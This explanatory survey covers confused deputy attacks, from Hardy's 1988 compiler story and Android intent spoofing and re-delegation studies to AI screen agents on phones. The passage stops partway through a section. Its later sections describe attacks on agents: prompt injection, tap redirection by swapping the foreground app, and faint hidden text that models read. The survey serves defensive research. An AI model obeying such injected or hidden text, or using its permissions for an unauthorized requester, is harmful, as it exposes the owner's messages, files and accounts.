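# Confused deputy attacks among AI agents that share one device's permissions

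## What a confused deputy is and how agents come to share a device's permissions

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a requester who has no right to it. The program does the job its developers gave it, but for the wrong party, so it need not be malicious and nobody has to break into it. The fault is decades old and has appeared in compilers, web browsers and phone apps. It matters again because of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. An agent on a phone or laptop can often access its owner's messages, files and accounts, and it also reads text from apps, websites and other agents that the owner trusts much less.

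### The compiler and the billing file

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The engineers also had the compiler write statistics on which language features people used to a file in SYSX. For that it needed the "home files license", a permission that let a program write to any file in its own directory. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license,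 and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every access check in this sequence passed. The user had the right to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. If the compiler refused names in other directories, it would block people who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could hardly refuse SYSX by name, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. The output code was correct when programmers wrote it, and granting the license made it wrong without any change to the code.

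Hardy says the loss occurred because the compiler ran with authority "stemming from two sources". The user who started it supplied the authority meant for writing the debugging output, and the license supplied the authority meant for writing the statistics. The programmers knew which authority belonged to which write, but the compiler had no way to pass that information to the operating system, which recorded only that the request came from the compiler. Hardy's eventual remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and carries the right to use it.

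In computer security, a principal is a person, app or agent whose permissions the system can tell apart from those of others. The requester is the principal that asks for an action, and a deputy is a program that holds permissions and acts on requests from others. Many systems decide what to allow with an access-control list, a record kept with each resource of which principals may use it and how. Such a list can specify whether the compiler may write to the billing file, but it doesn't record on whose behalf the compiler is writing. Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. The home files license is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to everything a program does, whoever asked for it.

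*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is acting, from authorization, which decides whether a given action is allowed. Tymshare's system identified the compiler correctly, but it authorized the write using the compiler's rights when it should have used the user's.

### A formal condition

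Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the fault as a condition on a permission graph. The nodes of the graph are users, files, databases, tools and the agent itself. R is the set of its arrows, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may access or influence the second. Suppose an authenticated user has started a task and the agent's next action accesses some resource. The agent is a confused deputy if:

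- (user, resource) ∉ R, so the user has no right to the resource, and
- (agent, resource) ∈ R, so the agent does.

In one example, an employee asks an office agent to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent can open it because it needs the data for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it gives the employee access that the employer withheld. A stricter identity check wouldn't prevent this, because the login is genuine.

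*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence of that request. The last two conditions matter because many programs hold rights that their users lack. An agent that reads the salary table every month to run the payroll is not confused, because no employee's request led it to read the table.

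Taken literally, though, both definitions are too broad. Hardy's compiler updated the statistics file whenever someone ran it. If the user had no right to write to that file, running the compiler made it use a right the user lacked, even though it was working as intended. Gallo allows for such cases by letting a principal's privileges include operations it is entitled to cause, as well as those it may perform itself. On that reading, the user was entitled to cause an entry in the statistics file but not to cause debugging text to be written to the billing file. For the same reason, an agent acts properly when it tells employees their own pay from a database that none of them may open.

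So the condition depends on a policy for what each requester may bring about through the deputy, and an ordinary access-control list does not contain one. Somebody could write that policy in an afternoon for a compiler with two outputs, but it would be much more work for an agent that takes any request in plain language.

The requester can also be another agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes the same pattern between two agents. An agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a properly authorized instruction.

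### Prompt injection, collusion and excess permission

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction, such as a line in an email that tells an office assistant to forward the customer list. Writers on agent security disagree about how it relates to confused deputy attacks. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent manipulated "via injected content". Surapani and colleagues instead treat injection as one type of confused deputy attack, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. Siu and colleagues distinguish the two by who gave the command. They require an indirect prompt injection to come from an unauthenticated source and involve an action that does not serve the user's task, whereas a confused deputy attack requires an authenticated user who lacks permission for the action.

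Prompt injection is best described as one way to cause a confused deputy. Whoever wrote the malicious email has no rights to the customer list and relies on the agent's. But the salary request and Hardy's story involve no injected text. Injection can also happen without a confused deputy, as when hidden text on a web page spoils a summary but the agent uses no permission that the page's author lacked. The difference affects the choice of defense. A filter that recognizes injected instructions would let the salary request through, because an employee typed it openly into the proper box.

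Collusion differs from a confused deputy attack in that both apps are malicious and pool their permissions. Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012), reserve "confused deputy" for attacks in which a malicious app exploits an unprotected interface of a benign one. Their example of collusion is Soundcomber, in which one app has permission to record audio and monitor calls and another has permission to use the internet. Neither could do much harm alone, but together they can pick up a credit card number that the user speaks during a call and send it to an attacker.

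An honest deputy's developer might add a check on callers or accept one from the operating system, but a colluding developer would look for a way around it. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues leave deliberate sharing out of their defense because a malicious deputy could abuse its permissions directly. Bugiel and colleagues try to stop both confused deputy attacks and collusion, and conclude that stopping collusion requires the system to enforce restrictions independently of the apps. An agent manipulated by injected text counts as an honest deputy, however much harm it does, because its developer does not want to help the attacker.

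Of these problems, excess permission is the easiest to mistake for a confused deputy. An agent that can delete any file on a computer when its task needs only one folder is dangerous even if nobody sends it a hostile request, because it could delete the wrong files by mistake. *Delegation Without Trust* lists over-broad scope as a separate threat and says of the confused deputy, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

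Narrower permissions help, but they do not remove the fault. If Tymshare had let Hardy's compiler write only to the statistics file, instead of the whole directory, the billing records would have been safe. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler, which needed permission to write there, would have overwritten it. Hardy warns readers who look for other solutions that this file needs protection too.

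### How programs come to share permissions

Whether two programs on a device can have different permissions depends on what the operating system treats as a principal, which on a desktop is normally the person. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, Windows creates a token recording the user's identity and privileges at logon, and every process that runs for the user carries a copy. Felt and colleagues describe Linux similarly, with an application running in the user's name and inheriting the user's access to resources such as the camera. An access check therefore treats a game, a text editor and an AI agent under one account the same way.

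Two ordinary programs under one account therefore cannot meet the formal condition with respect to each other, since neither has a right that the other lacks. The requesters without rights are mostly people outside the account who wrote the web pages, emails or shared documents that the agent reads. The operating system has no record of these people, so if one of them prompts the agent to delete a file, the system attributes the deletion to the user.

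Android instead treats each app as a separate principal. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, the system gives every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. By default, an app cannot read another app's data or dial the phone. Each app holds only the permissions granted to it, so a torch app and a messaging app on the same phone can have different permissions. Apps can still send each other requests through messages called intents, and a privileged app that acts on these requests without properly checking the sender's permissions becomes a classic confused deputy.

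The separation suits apps that do one thing, but it hinders an assistant that should order dinner, book a taxi and text a friend the arrival time. Developers have responded with screen agents, which read the display and inject taps and typing. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian et al., 2026) argues that this design fundamentally conflicts with Android's app isolation, and identifies three ways such agents gain access to other apps.

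An agent can control a phone through an accessibility service, a kind of app that helps people who cannot easily use a touchscreen. Google's *Create an accessibility service* says these services can click buttons, scroll lists, press Back and open the notification shade on the user's behalf. Another way is through the Android Debug Bridge, a debugging interface for developers. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually works. The agent runs on a separate computer, fetches a screenshot from the phone, passes it to a model that can interpret images, and sends back a tap or some text, repeating these steps until the task is done. Only phone makers and their partners can use the third way, which is to build an agent into the system with privileges that ordinary apps never get. Zhang and colleagues name Xiaomi's XiaoAi, ByteDance's Doubao and Samsung's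 Bixby, all with direct access to sensors, system services and protected interfaces.

Any of these means lets the agent do, in practice, most of what the owner could do by hand. Even without permission to send text messages, it can open the messaging app, type a message and press Send. Android then checks whether the messaging app has permission to send texts, which it does. As at Tymshare, the check succeeds because it covers only the program that performs the last step, not whoever wanted it done. Anyone who can influence the agent can therefore use the permissions that the owner granted to each app separately.

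Consumers now use such agents on their phones. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had Google's assistant buy groceries, order food and book rides on a year-old phone, after the feature had debuted on the Pixel 11. *Gemini's AI task automation will work with dozens of apps* (Shaik, 2026) reported the feature's extension on Samsung's Galaxy phones. Google may also be formalizing this kind of access. *Android's most powerful app permission* (Vargas, 2026) described an unfinished Android 17 permission that may let trusted apps control what is on the screen even while the phone is locked.

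### Why a language model is easy to confuse

Hardy's compiler produced its statistics and its debugging output as separate tasks, so a programmer could have labeled each write with the authority behind it if the system had allowed it. A programmer has no comparable place to put such labels in a language model, because the owner's request, the developer's standing instructions, a web page and another agent's reply all enter the same context, the running text from which the model predicts what comes next.

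*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in division between data and instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into, say, a field on a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. Developers can mark outside text as data or train a model to prioritize genuine instructions, but David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction the technology lacks, which make attacks harder without ruling them out.

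His claim is weaker than the phrase suggests. He writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, which is a judgment about current models, not a proof. That judgment is still enough to guide decisions today about what an agent may access on a phone.

A model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would still be vulnerable to the salary request, because the request is an instruction and plain language does not carry the requester's rights. The file name that the Tymshare user typed did not show whether that user could write to the file, and "show me all employee salaries" does not show whether the requester may see them. Adding "the finance director has approved this" only adds more text. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.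 When one agent's output becomes the next agent's prompt, the next agent defers to it in the same way.

The software around the model often cannot make up for this. Surapani and colleagues point out that the component that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may be four separate parties. If the service receives only a valid credential, it has no way to determine whose request led to the call. Siu and colleagues say a full check would have to identify which inputs led the model to the action and where each input came from. They treat both as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate, because a neural network keeps no explicit record of either and an observer has to infer them.

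In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Checking whether an action serves the user's goal is a plausible approximation, but it would allow this payment because paying for groceries fits the task. Siu and colleagues still call the case a violation, because only the user should decide which card to charge. Their own combined formula would also allow it, since it excuses an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. To catch the case, a developer needs a rule about who may choose the card and a record of where the choice came from.

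## How Android apps were made to lend their permissions

Phone security researchers tried to supply such rules and records long before AI agents ran on phones. Android gives each app its own permissions, so the system can distinguish a deputy from a requester. But it also encourages apps to use each other's functions, which gives a malicious requester many deputies to try.

### Intents, hijacking and spoofing

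*Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android* (Chin, Felt and colleagues, 2011) describes an intent as a message that declares a recipient and may carry data. An explicit intent names the recipient, while an implicit intent describes an operation and Android finds an app that offers it. For example, when someone taps a street address in a contacts app, the app could send an explicit intent to Google Maps or an implicit one that any map app may answer.

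Intents go to components, the parts that make up an app. An activity is a screen, a service works in the background, and a broadcast receiver waits for announcements, such as the system's notice that the phone has finished starting. Other apps can reach a component only if it is exported. In 2011, a developer could export one by accident, because declaring an intent filter had the same effect as setting the export flag. An intent filter lists the kinds of implicit intent that a component handles. Developers often declared filters so that the parts of their own app could find each other, which also opened those parts to every app on the phone. A filter does not restrict senders, because any app can write an intent that matches it or bypass it with an explicit intent. To limit senders, a developer has to require a permission or check the caller's identity in code.

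In intent hijacking, a malicious app declares that it handles some operation and receives an implicit intent meant for another app. If the intent was supposed to open a payment screen, the attacker can show an imitation and collect the card details. When several activities match and there is no default, Android asks the user to choose, but in 2011 it picked between matching services at random without asking. A hijacker can gain more than data by intercepting a pending intent, which one app creates for another to send and which carries its creator's permissions.

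In spoofing, the attacker sends a forged intent to an exported component whose developer expected messages only from the same app or the system. One app that Chin and colleagues examined, ICE, shows medical details on a locked screen for paramedics. Some of its receivers were public because they listened for system announcements, but they did not check that an incoming intent was one. Another app could therefore remove the medical details from the lock screen. Spoofing becomes a confused deputy attack when the action it triggers requires a permission that the sender lacks.

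To find out how common these faults were, Chin and colleagues built ComDroid, a tool that inspects an app's compiled code without running it. They applied it to the 50 most popular paid apps on Android's store and 50 popular free ones. It produced 1,414 warnings, 1,013 about intents that another app might intercept and 401 about components that another app might call. At least one warning about activity hijacking appeared in 97% of the apps, although on average only about 28% of the intents that opened a screen were exposed to it.

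A warning marks an opening that may be deliberate or harmless. Chin and colleagues picked 20 of the apps at random and reviewed all 181 of their warnings by hand, writing attack code when they could not judge a warning without it. They found 34 vulnerabilities in 12 of the 20 apps. Another 100 warnings pointed to attacks that would work but only annoy the user, for example by turning on a flashlight.

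By their breakdown, 19 of the 34 vulnerabilities were on the sending side, where hijacking occurs, and 15 were on the receiving side, where spoofing occurs. Fourteen of the 19 could be exploited only if the attacker also tricked the user, perhaps into choosing the wrong app from a menu. (Chin and colleagues call these 14 "spoofing vulnerabilities", though none involves a forged intent.) All 15 on the receiving side could be exploited without any mistake by the user. The sample is small, but it suggests that forging intents was more reliable for attackers than hijacking them.

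Developers' carelessness explains only some of this. Chin and colleagues also reviewed ten financial and commercial apps whose developers had clearly thought about security, and found vulnerabilities in four, though none that put financial information at risk. They concluded that Android's intent system was confusing, largely because developers used the same kind of message within an app and between apps.

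### From exposed components to working attacks

Felt and colleagues studied cases in which a forged intent does use the recipient's permissions. They call the fault permission re-delegation, which occurs when an app with a permission performs the protected action for an app without it, and the user has no part in the decision. It can happen because a developer exposed an internal function by accident, an attacker calls a public function in a situation the developer did not foresee, or the developer tried to offer a limited version of a permission and got the limits wrong.

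Their survey covered 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held a sensitive permission and had a service or broadcast receiver that any app could call. They focused on services and receivers because both can act in the background, unseen by the user. By this measure 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps. Re-delegation was possible in these apps, but many of them may have handled requests safely.

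To find actual faults, Felt and colleagues disassembled the 11 at-risk core apps and built a call graph for each, a map of which functions call which others. They then searched the graphs for paths from a public component to a system function that requires a permission. A path might never run in practice, so they wrote a test case for each one and counted the path only if they observed the protected action. They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 core apps, present on every Android 2.2 phone. The true number was probably higher, since their tool could not follow some common programming patterns and Android's documentation of its permissions was incomplete.

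One of the five was Settings, the phone's control panel. When the user pressed certain buttons, the Settings screen sent an intent to a broadcast receiver in the same app, and the receiver turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off. The receiver accepted this message from any app, because the developers had assumed that only their own screen would send it. An app with no permissions could therefore switch on location tracking, which normally requires the user's approval. Another was Desk Clock. An unprivileged app could make it sound an alarm with no end time, and the phone would ring and vibrate until somebody stopped the clock's process. Felt and colleagues reported their findings to the Android team, which confirmed and fixed several of the faults.

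Android already let developers check who was calling, but Felt and colleagues had evidence that urging them to do so would not work. About 9% of the apps in their survey checked callers' permissions while running, but mostly for other purposes. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one used such a check to protect a service or receiver. The researchers attributed this partly to incentives, because when a deputy misuses its permissions, the phone's owner suffers and the deputy's developer usually does not. They had a similar objection to giving deputies capabilities to use on a requester's behalf, because a badly written deputy could present its own capability instead of the requester's.

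### Reducing the deputy's permissions

Felt and colleagues' answer was IPC Inspection, a change to the operating system that applies whether or not a developer cooperates. IPC stands for inter-process communication, the exchange of messages between separately running programs. The system keeps a list of each app's current permissions, which at first are the ones the user granted. When a requester sends the deputy a message, the system replaces the deputy's list with the permissions that both apps hold:

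P(deputy) after the message = P(deputy) before ∩ P(requester)

The requester's list stays the same. When the deputy tries a protected action, the system checks the shortened list and blocks the action if the permission is missing.

Suppose a messaging app may send texts and use the internet, and a game may only use the internet. Once the game has sent it a request, the messaging app can still use the internet but can no longer send texts. The game cannot avoid this by sending the request through a third app, because its message reduces the third app's permissions before that app can contact the messaging app. The rules never restore a removed permission, so repeated requests from different apps can only reduce an app's permissions further.

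Applied this simply, the rule would let any app disable another by sending it a message. To prevent that, the system starts a new copy of the deputy for each such request and leaves the copy the user is working with untouched. Some apps, such as a music player that keeps track of a playlist, cannot run twice. They must either refuse messages from requesters with too few permissions or lose permissions until they close.

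In tests on a modified version of Android 2.2, IPC Inspection blocked all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had found in the core apps. It also blocked every attack in a separate test suite that covered each way one Android app can contact another.

IPC Inspection can block legitimate actions. Beer Cloud, an app that finds bars serving a given beer, relied on a separate barcode scanner to identify the bottle. Beer Cloud had no camera permission, so under IPC Inspection the scanner would lose access to the camera as soon as Beer Cloud called it. The scanner already prompted the user before taking a picture, so the rule would prevent no attack here and would cause a false denial, which is when a defense blocks a legitimate action. Beer Cloud's developer could avoid this by requesting the camera permission, but then the app would hold a permission it never used directly. Of 20 randomly chosen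 apps, 11 either deliberately offered functions to other apps or called other apps, and Felt and colleagues thought these 11 might need minor changes.

Gallo's definition allows for an entitlement to cause an action without being allowed to perform it, but an intersection of permissions does not. Felt and colleagues suggested that the system could ask the user to lend the missing permission for a single request, but they did not build the prompt or study whether people would understand it.

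Bugiel and colleagues also objected that apps are likely to crash when they suddenly lose a permission, because developers often write no code to handle the loss of one granted at installation. They also asked how IPC Inspection would remove permissions such as internet access, which the Linux kernel enforces separately from the rest of Android's permission system.

IPC Inspection also leaves some data unprotected by design. It prevents a requester from causing a new call to a protected function, but it does not track data that earlier calls returned. An app that read the phone's location an hour ago can still pass the stored value to an app without the location permission. Felt and colleagues classified 142 protected functions and found that 84 performed an action and 58 only returned data.

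The system also does not intervene when a privileged app asks an unprivileged one for information and acts on a malicious reply. Felt and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would have broken ordinary apps. Beer Cloud, for instance, would have lost its location permission on receiving a barcode from a scanner app without that permission. They considered attacks through replies uncommon. That was reasonable for the apps of 2011, but it is harder to assume for AI agents, because much of the untrusted text agents read arrives in reply to their own requests.

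### Call chains and system-wide policies

*Quire*, also from 2011, by Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, keeps the deputy's permissions intact and attaches a record of the calling apps to each request. Whenever one app calls another, the modified Android gives the recipient a call chain, which lists the caller and the apps behind it. The recipient passes this chain on with any further request it makes. The component that guards the resource, or a system service acting for it, then checks that every app in the chain has the necessary permission.

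In the Quire paper's example, a malicious app without access to precise location calls a trusted map app that has it. The map app's developer never considered that its public function might be a security risk. When the map app asks the location service for a position, its request automatically includes the chain of apps behind it. The location service refuses because the first app in the chain lacks the permission. IPC Inspection would also block the request, but it would need a separate copy of the map app to do so. With Quire, one copy can serve several requesters at once because each request has its own chain. An app can also save a request for later together with its chain, whereas under IPC Inspection a saved request could run with the deputy's full permissions.

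Quire also lets an app that has decided a request is proper drop the earlier callers from the chain and act explicitly on its own behalf. The barcode scanner, for example, could ask the user and then open the camera under its own name. The protection stays in place unless a developer chooses to give it up. A dishonest app could invent earlier callers, but it would gain nothing, because each added name can only reduce what the request may do.

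The freedom to drop the chain is also Quire's main weakness. Felt and colleagues objected that Quire does not force developers to comply, and a developer who is too quick to drop the chain recreates the confused deputy. Bugiel and colleagues pointed out that colluding apps would drop it on purpose. Quire also does not cover stored data, because an app that hands over a saved location makes no protected call at which anyone could inspect the chain.

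Bugiel and colleagues moved the decision out of the apps. Their system maintains a graph of apps, system components, files and internet sockets, and links any two that have communicated. Before it allows a new link, it checks whether the link would complete a path that a policy forbids. One policy bars a third-party app that can monitor calls but lacks internet access from communicating, directly or through other components, with a third-party app that has internet access but cannot monitor calls. The check doesn't depend on the developers' intentions, so it would stop the two halves of Soundcomber from working together.

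Colluding apps can communicate without intents, so the system has to watch other channels too. Bugiel and colleagues added checks in the Linux kernel for shared files and local network connections. They also labeled each entry in Android's shared databases, such as the contacts list, with the apps that wrote it. If a policy forbids one app from passing information to another, the system hides the first app's entries from the second.

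To test the system, the researchers asked 25 students to try as many features of 50 popular apps as possible. The system detected every published attack the researchers reproduced, including Soundcomber, and to their surprise it caused no false denials. It added little delay, 0.4 milliseconds on average when it could reuse an earlier decision and about 6 when it could not.

The detection rate shows that the system could enforce its rules, but it shows little about attacks nobody had anticipated, because the policies contained rules aimed at the same attacks the researchers then ran. There were no false denials largely because the apps rarely communicated with one another directly. Bugiel and colleagues acknowledged that when an app with a "share with" button receives data, the system may be unable to tell an attack from something the user wants. An assistant whose purpose is to carry information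 between apps would present that problem constantly.

### The same fault inside Android

Later work also found re-delegation below the app level. Android provides most of its functions through more than 100 system services, which also call each other. In a 2020 doctoral thesis, *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, Gorski examined these calls in Android 8.1.

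When an app calls a function in one service, that function can identify the app. If it then calls a function in another service, the second function can generally identify only the first service as its caller. The first service has far more permissions than the app, so the second function's check will pass, and only an equivalent check in the first function can stop the app. For example, a function in the service that records app usage could put an app on a list that allows it to use the network and keep the phone awake. The function that maintains the list required a permission reserved for the system, but the usage service called it for any app without checking anything.

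Gorski's tool compared the permission checks at the two ends of each path through the services. It found 15,483 paths in which the first function lacked a check that the last one made. Most longer paths repeated a fault already visible in a single step, so he examined single steps first. This and a set of filters left 490 paths to read by hand. He judged 170 of them vulnerable. These were reached through 86 interfaces, 14 of which had an ordinary missing check rather than re-delegation. Many of the vulnerable paths let an app keep the phone awake, while others revealed whether the phone had a screen lock or let one user of a shared phone learn about another.

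These findings are less firmly established than the 15 vulnerabilities of 2011. Gorski confirmed them by reading code and built no working attacks, and when he wrote the thesis he was still discussing their validity with Google. In five of the 320 paths he rejected, the first function returned only a harmless part of the protected data, and in 15 it required a token that the caller could get only from a properly protected function. These functions were acting properly as deputies, although they made fewer permission checks than the functions they called. A tool that compared only permissions could not recognize this, so someone had to read the code to decide.

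### What Android adopted and what it left to developers

Chin and colleagues had proposed two changes to Android. The first would send an implicit intent to a matching component in the sender's own app before any other app could receive it. The second would, in most cases, stop Android from exporting a component just because it declared an intent filter. They estimated that the first change would remove 106 of the warnings in their 100 apps and the second would remove 50. Neither change broke any of the 20 apps they tested by hand.

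Android eventually addressed both problems by requiring developers to make an explicit choice. According to *Android 12 Behavioral Changes*, documentation from Kony, a maker of app-building software, since Android 12 developers have had to declare whether a component with an intent filter is exported. If the declaration is missing, users cannot install the app on newer phones. A developer can still make the wrong choice but can no longer export such a component by leaving out the declaration.

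Android 14 did something similar for messages within an app. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation site, implicit intents from apps built for that version reach only exported components. A developer has to name a private component or its app to contact it, which prevents a malicious app from receiving the intent instead. Android 14 also rejects pending intents that recipients could alter and that don't specify a destination. The restriction on implicit intents broke some existing code. One developer reported on the Google Issue Tracker that an app's broadcasts to itself no longer arrived, and Google's engineers replied that this was intended and that the developer should make the intent explicit.

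Android 16 addressed intent redirection, a fault that closely resembles the one in Hardy's compiler. A malicious app sends a vulnerable app an intent with a second intent inside it, and the vulnerable app launches the inner one. Because the launch comes from the vulnerable app, it can reach that app's private components. Android Developers' *Intent redirection* describes a protection that is on by default and should not affect most apps. Developers can switch it off for a particular intent if it interferes with a legitimate use. InfoQ (2025) reported the protection while Android 16 was still in beta.

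Google still advises developers not to forward such intents at all, or else to check where they lead and remove any file permissions attached to them. Its list of common mistakes includes assuming that a permission check blocks unauthorized requests by itself. The check only returns a result, and the request goes ahead unless the program acts on that result.

Other protections work only if developers opt in. A copy of Android's source code kept by the e Foundation, which develops its own version of the system, includes an option that lets apps refuse intents that do not match their declared filters. Turning it on closes the bypass Chin and colleagues described, in which a sender ignores the filter and addresses the component directly.

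Android Developers' *Behavior changes* for apps built for Android 17 lists the confused deputy among the attacks that new limits on opening screens from the background should reduce. Developers are to replace a setting that broadly allows such launches with one that allows them only while the calling app is visible. Android Developers' *Behavior changes* for all apps describes a permission that the system still grants automatically. When one app shares a file with another through certain common intents, the recipient gets permission to read and modify it. Google plans to change this in Android 18 and recommends that developers start granting these permissions explicitly.

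These measures restrict which messages reach a component and what those messages can carry. Unlike IPC Inspection and Quire, they do not compare the requester's permissions with the deputy's when the deputy acts. If an app deliberately exports a function that uses its permissions, its developer still has to decide who may call it and write the code to enforce that. A screen agent's taps bypass most of these controls because they reach an app as screen touches rather than intents.

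## Phone agents that act through the screen

A screen agent repeatedly reads the screen, has a model choose an action, and carries it out. Some agents read Android's list of the buttons and text fields as well as the screenshot. This process can go wrong without an attacker. In an example from Qian and colleagues, an agent decides to tap a button that sends a message, a phone call comes in while the model is still working, and the tap answers the call.

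The loop relies on the screen staying the same until the tap arrives, but any app that can change the display can break that assumption. Anyone who can get text onto the display can also break the assumption that the agent can trust what the screen shows.

### Taps that reach the wrong app

Qian and colleagues tested the first assumption on six popular open-source Android agents. They added attack code to an ordinary app that held none of Android's "dangerous" permissions, which protect private data and sensitive functions. The user asks the agent to do something harmless in this app, and the agent reads a harmless screen. While the model is reasoning, the app uses a normal Android intent to bring a different app to the front, so the agent's tap lands on that second app. In one example, a tap meant to create a note buys something in a shopping app.

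Redirecting a single action in this way worked 100% of the time on all six agents. The researchers also set 15 tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and turning on a VPN. They list eight as needing only one redirected action. Every agent carried out at least ten of the tasks for the attacker, and two carried out all 15. The average time between reading the screen and acting ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task, which is far longer than it takes to switch apps.

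The root cause is that Android delivers a tap to whichever app is showing at that point on the screen, and the agent can't specify which app it meant. Some of the six agents choose a button from Android's list of screen elements but then convert it to the coordinates of the button's center, which discards the information about which app the button belonged to. Developers rely on coordinates because the labels in that list are often missing or inconsistent. Android handles a person's taps the same way, but a person usually notices when the screen changes.

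Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define this kind of fault for agents that use web browsers. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u the state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second condition matters because screens change constantly and most changes are harmless. A clock that advances by a minute does not alter what a tap on "Send" refers to. Programmers have long known of a similar fault in file systems, where a program checks a file by name and an attacker makes the name point to another file before the program opens it.

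The redirected tap is an unusual confused deputy attack. The malicious app cannot send a text message and the agent in practice can, but nobody asks the agent to send one. The agent's reasoning is correct for the screen it saw. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) applies its title phrase to such cases, in which an agent authorizes an action it would have refused if it had seen the screen's true state. A filter for malicious instructions would miss the attack because it contains none. None of the 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal flagged Qian and colleagues' test app either.

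### Rechecking just before the tap

An agent could look at the screen again just before it acts and cancel the action if something has changed. Qian and colleagues did not test any fix. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking that the app in the foreground is the one the agent expects, but they report no test of this. The existing experiments used desktop computers and browsers.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds between an agent observing the screen and acting on it, across ten tasks on a Linux desktop. Xu's defense takes a fresh screenshot before each click and compares the area around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. It stopped all 135 attacks that opened a new window during the gap and all 45 that raised a hidden window over a button. It added less than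 a tenth of a second per action and caused no false alarms in 30 runs without an attacker.

The result for the 135 attacks is weaker evidence for the defense than it looks, because only 30 of 135 such attacks redirected a click in the same set-up without it. The defense therefore mostly stopped attacks that would have failed to redirect a click anyway. The result for the 45 attacks is better evidence, because all of them had worked without the defense. In another 45 trials, the attack changed how a web page responded to a click without changing the page's appearance. The defense stopped one of these attacks, and only because an unrelated animation happened to trigger it.

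Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. All ten acted on outdated information in at least some cases. Three agents that select page elements by identity rather than position still selected the right element when the layout shifted. But they accepted changed prices and submitted expired codes, because the element was the right one and only its meaning had changed.

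Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents. It records changes to the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if any could matter. In ten runs of each of the 14 cases, all 14 produced the fault without the monitor and none did with it. Warning the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. They acknowledge that the monitor may also cancel legitimate actions when an advertisement refreshes, but do not report how often this happens.

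Given these results, rechecking the screen before a tap looks promising on phones. Qian and colleagues' attack replaces the whole app, which is easier to detect than a new window or an altered price. But a recheck still leaves a short gap before the tap. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds and argue that an attacker could hardly time a change to fall within it. The gap would close only if the system that delivers the action also did the checking. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition, such as the identity of the target, and refuse the action if the condition no longer holds.

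Where developers put a check matters as much as what it looks for, because any time an agent spends thinking after the screenshot gives another app more time to change the screen. Qian and colleagues warn that safety measures that make an agent reason for longer widen the gap between the screenshot and the action. They did not measure this effect separately, but it follows from how the loop works. Xu avoided using a second model for the recheck because it would have added about five seconds to every step, and by then the new screenshot would be out of date as well.

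### Text that people cannot see

An agent can recheck that the screen hasn't changed, but it may have been wrong to believe what the screen showed in the first place. Zhang and colleagues tried seven attacks on five open-source frameworks that run on a computer and control a connected phone. Each framework was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks.

Some of the attacks use on-screen text that the model may read but the phone's owner doesn't notice. This is possible because a screenshot records every pixel, including text too faint for a person to notice and parts of the image hidden by the phone's rounded corners or camera opening. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on faint text, and each read it in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness.

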